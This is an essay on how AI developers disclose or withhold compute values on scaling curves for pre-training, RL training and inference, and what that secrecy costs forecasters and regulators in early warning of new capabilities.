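# Secrecy about how new AI training methods scale, and the early warning it removes

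## What a scaling curve is and how it can warn of new capabilities

A scaling curve plots an AI model's performance against a resource its developer puts into it, usually compute, which researchers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Researchers fit a formula, called a scaling law, to such a curve and use it to predict performance at a larger scale than anyone has tried. From 2020, AI developers published scaling laws for the standard way of training language models, and people outside the companies could use them to estimate what the next, larger model would do. Reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning to work at length on a problem before answering, and less has been published about how they scale. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), for instance, includes a chart of accuracy on a mathematics exam rising with training compute, but the compute axis has no numbers.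 A reader can forecast from the chart that somewhat more training of the same kind would probably have raised accuracy somewhat further. Forecasters also want to know how much further, at what cost and how soon, which are harder to tell.

### Pre-training, RL training and inference compute

A language model requires compute at three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Researchers track its progress by the loss, a number that falls as the model gives higher probability to the correct next token. In RL training, which follows, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and the training algorithm rewards correct answers, which makes similar attempts more likely. The third stage is inference, when the finished model answers questions. It uses more compute when it reasons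 for longer or makes several attempts at the same question.

Each stage has its own curve, because the curves measure different things. Pre-training yields a learning signal at every token. In RL training, a whole answer, which can run to many thousands of tokens, earns a single reward. Researchers usually measure RL performance by the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which cannot exceed 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) found that an S-shaped curve fitted its RL runs more stably than the power law that researchers use for pre-training. An inference curve may also plot the pass rate, but against compute per question, which whoever runs the model can change after training has ended. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers now scale models in this way.

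So a forecaster cannot predict RL progress from a published pre-training scaling law. OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling its RL method "differ substantially" from those on pre-training. The amounts of compute differ too. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, took 100,000 GPU-hours of RL training, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute, and that RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. When RL's share is that small, a developer can multiply its RL compute several times over without changing the total cost much.

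### Reading a logarithmic axis

Most scaling charts have a logarithmic compute axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor, usually ten. If accuracy rises in a straight line on such a chart, from 40% to 50% over one tenfold step, then to 60% and 70% over the next two, each gain of ten points requires ten times as much compute as the previous model used. The model at 70% therefore needs a thousand times the compute of the model at 40%.

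The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that charts with a logarithmic compute axis make progress look better than it is. One of his examples shows results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The most expensive version of o3 used more than 1,000 times the inference compute of the cheapest version of o1, but the chart shows that gap as three steps, each a tenfold increase. This is a fair warning to casual readers, but the logarithmic axis is still convenient for forecasters because developers have tended to raise compute by multiples.

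Pre-training charts usually put the loss on a logarithmic axis as well, and there a straight line means a power law. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns) and found that, when the developer divides compute well between model size and text, the loss follows

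L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, C is compute in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each) and C₀ is a fitted constant of about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, a cut of about 11%. For example, the formula gives a loss of 2.66 at one petaflop-day and 2.37 at ten. Roughly speaking, the probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 7% to a little over 9%. Cutting the loss by another 11% requires raising compute to a hundred petaflop-days.

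With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord reads the same factor off the published chart, and he told 80,000 Hours that a second halving would take a million times more again. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, adds that slopes can differ between experimental regimes, so a power law is best taken as a description of the range that researchers have measured.

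*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) corrected earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase into a bigger model, partly because their fixed training schedules made short runs look worse than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, then outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same amount of compute. An outsider can therefore predict a model's performance from its compute only for a given training recipe, since a better recipe can improve a model without any change in compute.

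Someone who can predict the next model's loss must still work out what that loss implies about its capabilities, such as whether it can find flaws in software. Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that a smooth fall in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in what a model can do. An RL curve measures capability more directly because it plots success at tasks, but it covers only the tasks in the validation set. In *How to scale RL* (Interconnects, 2025), Nathan Lambert calls accuracy on RL datasets a far more bounded measure than next-token prediction, and he thinks RL scaling laws are, for now, mainly useful for choosing between training methods.

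### Slope, position and ceiling

A forecaster can take three separate quantities from a scaling curve. The slope is how fast performance rises per tenfold increase in compute. The position is where on the compute axis a model stands. The ceiling is the level at which the curve flattens. The formula that Khatri and colleagues fit to RL runs has a term for each:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

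R₀ is the pass rate before RL training, A is the ceiling, and B sets the curve's steepness. C_mid is the compute at which half of the total gain has occurred. A particular model's position on the curve is its own compute, C, which means little unless it can be compared with C_mid.

The Forethought essay on inference charts explains that these quantities can change independently. An improvement that reduces the compute needed for every score by the same factor moves the whole curve to the left without changing its shape. A steeper slope is a bigger achievement. Ord's example is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice. With pruning, the compute needed to look further ahead still grows exponentially, but with half the exponent, so the slope on a logarithmic chart doubles. A higher ceiling makes it possible to reach scores that no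 amount of compute could have achieved before.

The slope of a scaling curve isn't enough to predict when a model will cross a threshold. In an invented example, regulators worry about any model that scores 80% on some test of hacking skill. A developer's latest model scores 56%, and its published curve rises 12 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, so gaining the remaining 24 points would take a hundred times as much compute. If the latest model used 10²³ FLOP of RL compute and the developer can already afford 10²⁵, the next training run could cross the threshold. If the latest model used 10²⁵ FLOP, the most the developer could afford, and the budget grows fourfold a year, the crossing is a little over three years away. Without numbers on the compute axis, the chart looks the same in both cases. And if the curve flattens at 75%, this training method will never reach the threshold, however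 much compute the developer uses.

The ceiling is the hardest of the three to see in advance. With invented values of 20% for the starting pass rate, 60% for the ceiling and 1 for B, the formula gives a score of 23.6% at a tenth of C_mid, 40% at C_mid and 56.4% at ten times C_mid. These three points lie exactly on a straight line when C is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Extending that line predicts 72.7% after the next tenfold increase, but the formula gives 59.6%.

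Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found the same difficulty in real training runs. They fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable over that range. They then continued training to step 350, close to double the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The model trained on mathematics and coding levelled off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. The ceiling can also change with the details of the training method. When Khatri and colleagues raised the numerical precision of one layer of their model, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61, so a ceiling that outsiders infer from last year's method may not apply to this year's.

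Pre-training has a limit similar to the ceiling, a level below which the loss cannot fall. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data but wrote that their trends "must eventually level off", because nobody can predict natural language perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula includes a constant for the loss that even an ideal model would have.

If the compute axis has no numbers, readers can't tell the curve's position. They may not be able to tell its slope either. As Forethought points out about Kaplan's charts, anyone can clip and stretch the axes until a line runs from corner to corner, so readers can't judge the slope from the line's angle on the page. They can see a ceiling only if the developer trained for long enough to reach the bend and chose to plot it.

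### Early warning and lead time

Early warning here means evidence that a capability is coming, available to outsiders before a model with that capability is in use. Lead time is the interval between that evidence and the first use of the capability, inside or outside the developer. Suppose a curve published in January implies that a planned training run will cross some threshold. The developer finishes the run in September, its engineers start working with the model in October, and the public gets it the following February. The lead time is nine months, from January to October. Internal use counts because a model that speeds up AI research or finds security flaws can have large effects before any customer sees it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments be able to see risks as they emerge during development, for example through continuous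 evaluation of models in internal use.

Regulators have the most obvious need for lead time. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the benefit as knowing in advance that systems are nearing dangerous thresholds, with time to prepare for incidents. Some of that preparation is institutional and slow. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that states must decide who will act, and with what authority and resources, well before a threshold is crossed. The same paper questions the value of forecasting, because experts disagree by orders of magnitude about timelines and capabilities can appear abruptly, and recommends that governments prepare for many possible futures instead. That is sensible, but a ministry with a limited budget still has to decide what to prepare for first, and a warning with an expected date would help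 it choose.

Forecasters would use the same evidence to put probabilities on dates, and others would use those forecasts to plan. Safety researchers would use it to decide what to build next, since tests for dangerous capabilities and safeguards against them take time to develop. They can tolerate some false alarms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) judges that being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is substantially worse than building the means of evaluation too early. The evidence would also inform the shorter-term decision of where to test most thoroughly. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses leading indicators of emerging capabilities and ways to identify the training runs that deserve fuller evaluation.

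The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers often have to weigh imminent advances before much scientific evidence exists, and says early warning systems may help. Many proposals for such systems rely on testing. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how repeated tests could reveal approaching dangers, and Apollo Research, which works on AI evaluation and governance, wants developers to share signs of precursor capabilities as soon as they find them, before deployment. But a model has to exist before it can be tested. If the developer's staff start using a model in the week its training ends, testing that model gives almost no lead time, although tests of its weaker predecessors may have given some. A scaling curve with its compute values can give warning before the training run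 begins.

A scaling curve can warn only of changes in what its vertical axis measures. A curve of exam scores, even if perfectly labelled, would warn of growing skill at breaking into computer networks only if someone had shown that the two rise together. *The Closing Window* (2026), which calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities to governments, concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that it is hard to infer a level of risk from a benchmark result.

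## What laboratories have shown and withheld since GPT-4

Absolute compute values began to disappear from scaling charts before the first reasoning models came out. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has two charts of how pre-training scales, both of which show compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own training compute. GPT-4 is at 1, and the models OpenAI used to make its forecasts are at a thousandth or less. Readers can work out the slope, but they can't tell how much compute GPT-4 used because OpenAI did not say how many FLOP the 1 represents.

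The first chart plots loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code. The report gives the form of the scaling law behind it, L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. It leaves out the fitted values of a, b and c. Kaplan and colleagues had published their constants in 2020, so anyone could use their law to predict loss from compute. Because OpenAI's code was private, nobody outside the company could measure another model's loss on it and add that model to the chart.

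The second chart is easier to relate to a skill. It plots the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a public set of Python programming problems. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and showed the results for the third-easiest group. It also kept only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in many attempts, because pass rates close to zero are very hard to estimate. This is statistically sensible, but it limits the chart to problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally, so a warning of a wholly new ability would have to come from the problems OpenAI left out.

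The report gives two reasons for withholding the model's training compute, size, hardware, data and training method: "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. OpenAI said it planned to give further details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. The launch posts for OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Muse Spark, discussed below, leave out compute values without explaining why.

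OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss shortly after the training run began and recorded its HumanEval forecasts before the run ended, but it published both only in its report on the finished model. The forecasts proved accurate, but only OpenAI's staff got any lead time from them. OpenAI said that it planned to register predictions before training later models.

### OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3

When OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. One plots accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both charts give accuracy as pass@1, the share of problems the model solves in a single attempt. OpenAI labelled both compute axes as logarithmic but put no values on them. The post also doesn't give o1's size or the amount of RL compute.

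Even so, Ord observed in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that each axis covers almost exactly a factor of 100. He also reproduces a later version of the charts, which he credits to OpenAI and dates to 2025, and the relative compute values printed on its axes confirm his reading. A careful reader could therefore still largely work out the slope without the missing numbers. But neither version shows how much compute was used, because both leave the starting point unknown.

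In the same post, OpenAI did explain why it hid o1's raw chains of thought, the text that the model writes as it reasons, from users. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring that text for signs of misbehaviour. Competition may well explain the blank axes too, since OpenAI had cited it for withholding GPT-4's compute, but that is a guess.

OpenAI showed the next chart in its launch video for o3 in April 2025. It plotted o1's and o3's scores on AIME as training went on, with the final o3 at ten times o1's compute. OpenAI also wrote that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude" in both training compute and inference-time reasoning. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI models, the presenters explained nothing beyond what was on the screen, so it was unclear which compute the axis measured. Epoch AI concluded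 that it was almost certainly RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart already scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If that figure had included pre-training, the model would hardly have solved any of the problems. The inference is convincing, but forecasters had to make it before they could use the chart.

The o3 chart discloses more than the o1 chart in one respect, since it covers four orders of magnitude of compute rather than two. However, it uses a different version of AIME, so readers can't simply join the two curves. Both charts measure mathematical skill, and as of November 2025, Ord knew of no RL training curve from OpenAI for any other benchmark. To compare o3 with GPT-5, released that August, he had to rely on charts of performance against the number of tokens each model used to answer.

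For programming, OpenAI gave scores before and after further training. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a rating of 2724 for o3 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, against 2214 for o1-ioi, a version of o1 trained further for such contests. The paper credits the improvement to more RL training. But o1-ioi also relied on human-designed strategies for choosing among its answers, while o3 worked out its own, so the gap of 510 points doesn't measure the effect of RL compute alone. In the o3 system card, the safety document that accompanied the release, OpenAI describes the training in words, writing that its models learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

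### Grok 4 and Muse Spark

In July 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, released a launch video for Grok 4 that included a bar chart of the compute used for successive Grok models, divided into pre-training and RL. According to Ord, the bars suggested that Grok 4's RL compute had caught up with its pre-training compute. Unlike OpenAI's o1 charts, which showed performance but not the amounts of compute, xAI's chart included no performance results, so it doesn't show how quickly performance improves with compute.

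The ratio is still useful for early warning, because it shows how much further RL compute can grow before it adds substantially to total training compute. Ord points out that once RL compute equals pre-training compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Outsiders who believe the bars therefore know that xAI had already made most of the RL increases that add little to the total, which they could not have learned from any of OpenAI's charts. They could also estimate Grok 4's RL compute if they had an independent estimate of its pre-training compute.

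In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every developer was still spending little on RL and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the smaller sums described any actual model, but outsiders could learn from the essay that developers had room to increase spending a hundredfold or more and meant to do so.

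Meta returned to publishing performance curves in April 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presents the first model from Meta's Superintelligence Labs and includes two plots of RL training, with compute "measured in steps". A step is one round of training, in which the model attempts a batch of problems and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters. The left-hand plot covers the problems Meta trained the model on, and shows pass@1 and pass@16 (the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts) rising in a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The right-hand plot shows accuracy on problems the model did not see in training. The post doesn't say which evaluation those problems come from or how much compute a step took.

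Training steps are a poor substitute for compute, as Meta's own account of Muse Spark shows. The model's training rewards correct answers but penalises long reasoning. On some evaluations, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again. An attempt with twice as many tokens takes at least twice as much compute to produce. If the training problems followed the same pattern, the compute per step rose, fell and rose again during the run, and a straight line plotted against steps could bend when plotted against FLOP.

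For pre-training, Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared the compute that its old and new recipes needed for the same performance. Meta says the new recipe needs less than a tenth as much as its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, which is again a relative figure. Fortune (2026) reported this claim, and also that Meta promised "smooth, predictable gains" and described a "scaling ladder" on which each generation validates the last. Meta also wrote that it was already developing larger models. If its curves are as predictable as it says, its staff have some idea of what those models will do. Outsiders can't make the same forecast from the straight line Meta published, because they don't know its units or which test it refers to.

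Meta fits a story of growing secrecy better than any other developer. *Life After Llama*, a news article on the release of Muse Spark, describes the model as a turn away from Meta's open-weight Llama models and reports that its parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods are undisclosed. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model. Epoch AI could estimate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, an earlier Meta model, at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

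### Fuller accounts from DeepSeek, Nvidia and Microsoft

Some developers have published much more. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that most frontier developers had disclosed relatively little about how they trained reasoning models, and that DeepSeek was the main exception. DeepSeek's paper on R1, released in January 2025, includes a chart of accuracy rising with RL training steps, roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic axis. DeepSeek also described its method well enough for outsiders to estimate the compute. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil's estimate that R1's RL training used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% of the compute used to pre-train the underlying model. That would have meant generating some 2 trillion tokens at a cost of about $1 million.

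That 20% is far above the 3.75% that Khatri and colleagues gave for R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained the two related models differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, a fivefold gap gives some idea of how uncertain such estimates were, even for the most open developer at the frontier.

Nvidia reported that the RL stage of its Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 chip-hours on H100s. Epoch AI converts this to about 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the pre-training compute of the Llama model it started from. Microsoft reported that Phi-4-reasoning, a small model, went through 90 RL steps, with 64 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem. Epoch AI read a typical answer length of 10,000 tokens off a graph and estimated that this RL stage used about 460 million tokens and 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. But both companies had first trained their models on reasoning written by stronger ones,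 DeepSeek-R1 in Nvidia's case and OpenAI's o3-mini in Microsoft's. The figures show how little RL a developer needs when it can learn from a model that already reasons well, but they are much weaker evidence of the compute used to train a model that advances the frontier.

The most detailed recent account is Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 technical report on a reasoning model that the company built without training on other developers' models. *MAI-Thinking-1* says it shares details in the hope of encouraging a more transparent and scientific approach to AI development. It gives enough information to estimate the compute used in pre-training. The model uses 35 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, and the main training phase covered 30 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

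The chapter on RL describes the method in just as much detail. It gives the training objective, the reward formula, the learning rate (10⁻⁶, slightly lower for long answers), the batch size and the rules for discarding out-of-date attempts. The system makes 128 attempts at each problem it trains on. The main science and mathematics dataset has more than 5 million samples, and a separate one has 160,000 competitive programming problems. For software engineering, the team built 265,617 working test environments from public code. Microsoft AI also names the evaluations on its RL curves, which are AIME 2025, a hard subset of LiveCodeBench v6 (competitive programming) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software).

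The chapter gives no figure for total RL compute in FLOP or GPU-hours, no count of the tokens that the model generated in RL training and no scaling law fitted to the curves. It reports that the largest RL job ran on 4,864 GB300 chips, of which 4,096 generated answers and 768 updated the model, but a reader can't tell whether the job ran for a week or for three months. In a single day it would have used almost 117,000 chip-hours, more than all of R1-Zero's RL training. The calculation used for Phi-4-reasoning doesn't work here because the chapter's text gives neither the total number of steps nor the average answer length.

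Details in the report show that the missing total would have been hard to define. Before making the full 128 attempts at a problem, the system makes 16 and drops the problem if fewer than 5% or more than 80% of them succeed. Those 16 attempts use compute even when the problem is dropped. When some runs collapsed, the team trained a fresh copy of the model on good answers from earlier in the training and resumed RL from there. It used the same technique to carry its progress over to newer pre-trained models. The team also raised the limit on answer length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. A single RL curve in the report therefore covers training on different underlying models with different length limits, and a scaling law fitted to it would mix the effects of all these changes with the effect of compute.

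The finished model isn't a point on those curves either, because Microsoft AI trained three specialist models with RL (one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for software and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety), trained a single model on their answers, and then gave that model a lighter round of RL. Epoch AI had the same difficulty a year earlier, when it noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company counted training compute for its reasoning models or what the preceding experiments had cost. Two developers could each publish an honest total for RL compute but include different things in it.

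### Results from models that outsiders could not yet use

OpenAI has twice published results for models it had not yet released, which is some evidence against the complaint that developers increasingly keep results to themselves until long after they have obtained them. On the day it announced o1, it released only an early version, o1-preview, but published scores for both. The unreleased o1 solved 74.4% of the AIME problems at the first attempt, against 44.6% for o1-preview, and its Codeforces rating was 1673 against 1258. Outsiders could therefore see how much stronger the unreleased model was. In February 2025, the paper on competitive programming reported results from early checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of o3, two months before the model's release in April.

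Announcements like these give the public some warning of what it will soon be able to use. Whether they give lead time in the stricter sense depends on when the developer's staff began to work with the model, which OpenAI didn't disclose in its post. The announcements come after training, so readers can learn nothing from them about the next model unless they can connect the scores to compute.

It is hard to tell whether developers now hold back more than they used to, because unannounced results leave no public trace. To measure a trend, a researcher would need to know when a developer first obtained each result and when it published it. The GPT-4 report indicates roughly when OpenAI made its forecasts, and shows that the company held them for most of a training run. The report came out in March 2023, so the practice isn't new. Ord writes that developers often treat the training curves of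 their most advanced models as confidential, but this describes current practice and doesn't show that secrecy has become worse.

Training methods do eventually become public. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that a specialised version of o1 had scored 213 points under the rules of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. OpenAI's post says little about how the model was trained. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) later described a complete pipeline for the same kind of contest, from collecting problems through RL to repeated correction of the model's answers. The paper notes that existing systems are often closed, or change the data, training, model size and inference compute all at once. It tries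 to separate those contributions, which a forecaster needs to do to tell how much of a gain came from RL. Publication two years later is too late to give early warning of the original capability, but it may help forecasters anticipate the next one.

### A mixed record

OpenAI's charts have disclosed more in some years and less in others. They gave relative compute values for GPT-4 in 2023, none for o1 in 2024, and then, in 2025, relative values for o1 and a longer curve for o3. The bigger change came with the GPT-4 report, which withheld absolute compute for ordinary pre-training. OpenAI continued that practice with its reasoning models.

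Competition doesn't fully explain what is missing, either. Microsoft AI published its reward formula, filtering rules and account of failed runs but omitted its total compute in FLOP, even though a rival could learn far more from what it published. The company may consider the total sensitive because it would reveal costs, or perhaps nobody thought it worth adding up across so many interrupted runs.

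The fullest accounts have tended to describe capabilities that some other developer already had. This pattern troubles forecasters most, because warning is most useful for capabilities that nobody has yet. Microsoft AI says its model does not lead the field. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, the model scored 46.0%, against 75.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1 about four months after OpenAI announced it, and Nvidia's model learned from R1.

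The table shows what each developer disclosed. "Relative" means that readers can compare a model's compute with that of another model or training stage but can't convert it to FLOP.

| Developer and model | Date | Slope given | Position given | Evaluation named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (pre-training) | March 2023 | Yes | Relative to GPT-4 | HumanEval; private code |
| OpenAI, o1 | September 2024 | Only by inference | No | AIME |
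| DeepSeek, R1 | January 2025 | Per step | Estimated by outsiders; GPU-hours later for R1-Zero | AIME |
| OpenAI, o1 (relabelled charts) | 2025 | Yes | Relative | AIME |
| OpenAI, o3 | April 2025 | Yes | Relative to o1 | AIME |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Relative to its own pre-training | None |
| Meta, Muse Spark | April 2026 | Per step | No | Not named |
| Microsoft AI, MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | Curves without a fitted law | Chips in the largest job, without its duration | AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench v6, SWE-bench Verified |

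## Four views on what the secrecy costs

Developers have given outsiders curves with no compute values, compute ratios on their own, and long technical reports that leave out the totals. People who study AI disagree about how much early warning these omissions have removed. Some think most of it is gone. A second group thinks outsiders can follow progress by other means, and a third thinks the curves never gave much warning of dangerous abilities. A fourth would keep the curves from the public but show them to officials. These views overlap, and Toby Ord supplies arguments for all four.

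### Most of the warning is lost

Suppose a developer finds a new way of turning compute into capability. It spends very little on the method at first, so it can multiply that spending many times before its total spending changes noticeably, and performance climbs quickly in the meantime. Only the developer's staff know how fast performance rises with spending and how far they have scaled the method. They can put the resulting model to work before announcing it, so outsiders learn of the capability only after it is in use.

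Developers could scale up RL training a great deal while adding little to total training compute. Ord gives an example in *How Well Does RL Scale?*: if the tenfold increase in RL compute between o1 and o3 took it from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, total training compute rose by only about 9%. He estimates that by October 2025 developers had scaled up RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Someone who tracked only total training compute could easily have missed the increase in RL. The developers could have reported it, but Ord calls them "reticent" about RL compute and cites the missing numbers on the o1 charts.

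Ord makes a more specific complaint about those charts in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). He wanted to know whether o1 did better than brute force, in which an ordinary language model attempts a problem hundreds or thousands of times and keeps the best answer. Other researchers' published curves for brute force were roughly straight on a logarithmic axis between scores of about 20% and 80%, and so was o1's. Ord guessed that o1 did better, because otherwise OpenAI probably wouldn't have needed so long to develop it, but he found little in the published data to confirm this. He had similar trouble comparing o1 with o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, because the public chart had no results for the two models at the same inference cost. He supposes that OpenAI has an internal chart with those results.

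Ord suggested that developers who publish such charts may not want readers to know how well inference compute is scaling. He told 80,000 Hours, more charitably, that companies seldom mean to deceive and are somewhat confused by their own charts. Forecasters lose the same information whether or not the companies mean to hide it.

His larger concern is progress that outsiders would not see at all. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he describes how a developer might use large amounts of inference compute inside the training process. His precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. It started with a neural network that evaluated positions without looking ahead. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which produced better play but used much more compute. DeepMind then trained the network to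 predict the moves the search had chosen, which made the network better even without search, and repeated the cycle with the improved network. Within 36 hours the program had overtaken an earlier version that had trained for months before beating the champion Lee Sedol.

A language model developer could try something similar by letting a model reason at great length and then training its successor to reach the same answers directly. Ord isn't sure this would work and lists several ways it might stall. If it did work, he writes, companies might greatly improve their leading models "without anyone outside knowing". Governments could not then be sure whether transformative AI was getting closer or whether they needed emergency measures. He concludes that policies requiring developers to disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans for greater ones would be very valuable.

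Research on internal deployment supports the last step of the argument, that a capability can be in use before outsiders hear of it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) starts from the expectation that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why this would leave outsiders uninformed. When a company releases a model, users report on it, and researchers, journalists and competitors examine it, whether or not the company cooperates. None of this happens with an internal model, so outsiders know only what the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, because regulators may have the power to demand more information but need to know that a system exists before they can ask about it.

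Kwon and Casper also point out that a company that uses its most capable model to speed up its own research is already influencing what the public will get and when. They are concerned with models in use, not with scaling curves. But a scaling curve with its compute values is one of the few kinds of evidence about an internal model that can exist before the model does, so its absence matters more if developers keep their best models to themselves.

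Ord's own figures make the argument less pressing for RL than it was. Once RL compute matches pre-training compute, further large increases in it noticeably raise total training compute, and in October 2025 he thought the leading developers were at or near that point. The argument now depends more on whether another method will start with little compute, as RL did. Nathan Lambert expects something similar. He writes in Interconnects that public science fell behind practice in RL because the method had so much untapped potential, and that this "will happen again with future eras" of language models.

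### Outsiders can manage without the curves

Forecasters mainly want to know what models will be able to do, and anyone with access to a released model can directly test what it can do now. Testing successive models on benchmarks, or measuring the length of the tasks they can complete, reveals a trend even if nobody outside knows how developers achieved it. The trend is almost up to date if public releases follow closely behind internal models. Open-weight models and academic research help explain the trend by showing how the training methods behave. A forecaster can then extend it, much as an analyst can forecast the price of solar panels without seeing the manufacturers' accounts.

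Tracking the trend across releases captures gains from better data, better algorithms and more inference compute, in whatever mix developers used, while even a perfectly labelled RL curve describes only one recipe. It also requires nothing from developers except access to their products.

Lambert supports the part of the case that concerns methods. He calls the laboratories' general approach to scaling RL "a poorly kept secret", and says that they can quickly build sizeable leads but that "information tends to flow out and be reproduced". Academics had struggled to copy the approach because they lacked stable training software and enough compute for experiments. The software improved a good deal over the summer of 2025, and he regards the study by Khatri and colleagues as a major step towards closing the gap. However, he thinks that how laboratories find which tricks work for a particular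 model and dataset remains well hidden. A forecaster may need that detail less than a rival does, if the general shape of the curve is public.

Ord's work shows that a determined reader can learn a lot from poor data. He used OpenAI's charts to compare the returns from RL compute with those from inference compute. He then reasoned that other leading developers were probably not getting notably better returns, because their models were roughly as good as OpenAI's. This inference works only for models outsiders can compare, so it would miss a developer that had a much better method but was still using it only internally.

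Expensive inference may even lengthen the warning, because a developer can show what a model achieves with a huge amount of compute per question long before most customers can afford to use it that way. Ord saw OpenAI's early o3 results on ARC-AGI, which cost about $3,000 a task at the highest setting, as a glimpse of what would later be affordable. In the Forethought essay on governance, he adds that if the first human-level systems cost more to run than human workers, researchers could study them and political leaders could see demonstrations before the systems transformed society.

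Such previews can mislead, too. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the released version of o3 scored about 50% on the puzzles, compared with about 80% for the preview. OpenAI had trained the preview on many similar puzzles and given it much more compute.

Relying on public tests becomes riskier as internal models get further ahead of public ones. In the same interview, Ord recalled a period when a cheap subscription gave access to the world's best system. Outsiders could assume that developers' staff had the same system, or that the public would get anything better within a few months. He thinks that period is over, and that a company could keep its most expensive settings for internal use.

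*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers could report benchmark scores for internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. This would extend the measured trend to the models that matter most for early warning, but outsiders would again depend on developers for the information. Neither Lambert nor Ord claims that outsiders can do without developers' help altogether, and Ord's call for mandatory disclosure suggests he thinks they can't.

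### The curves gave little warning in the first place

Some critics doubt that outsiders could have learned much about danger from a fully labelled curve. *AI scaling myths*, an essay that argues there is virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to artificial general intelligence, makes this objection about pre-training, pointing out that scaling laws "only quantify the decrease in perplexity". Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and nobody could tell from a fall in either whether the better model can plan a cyberattack.

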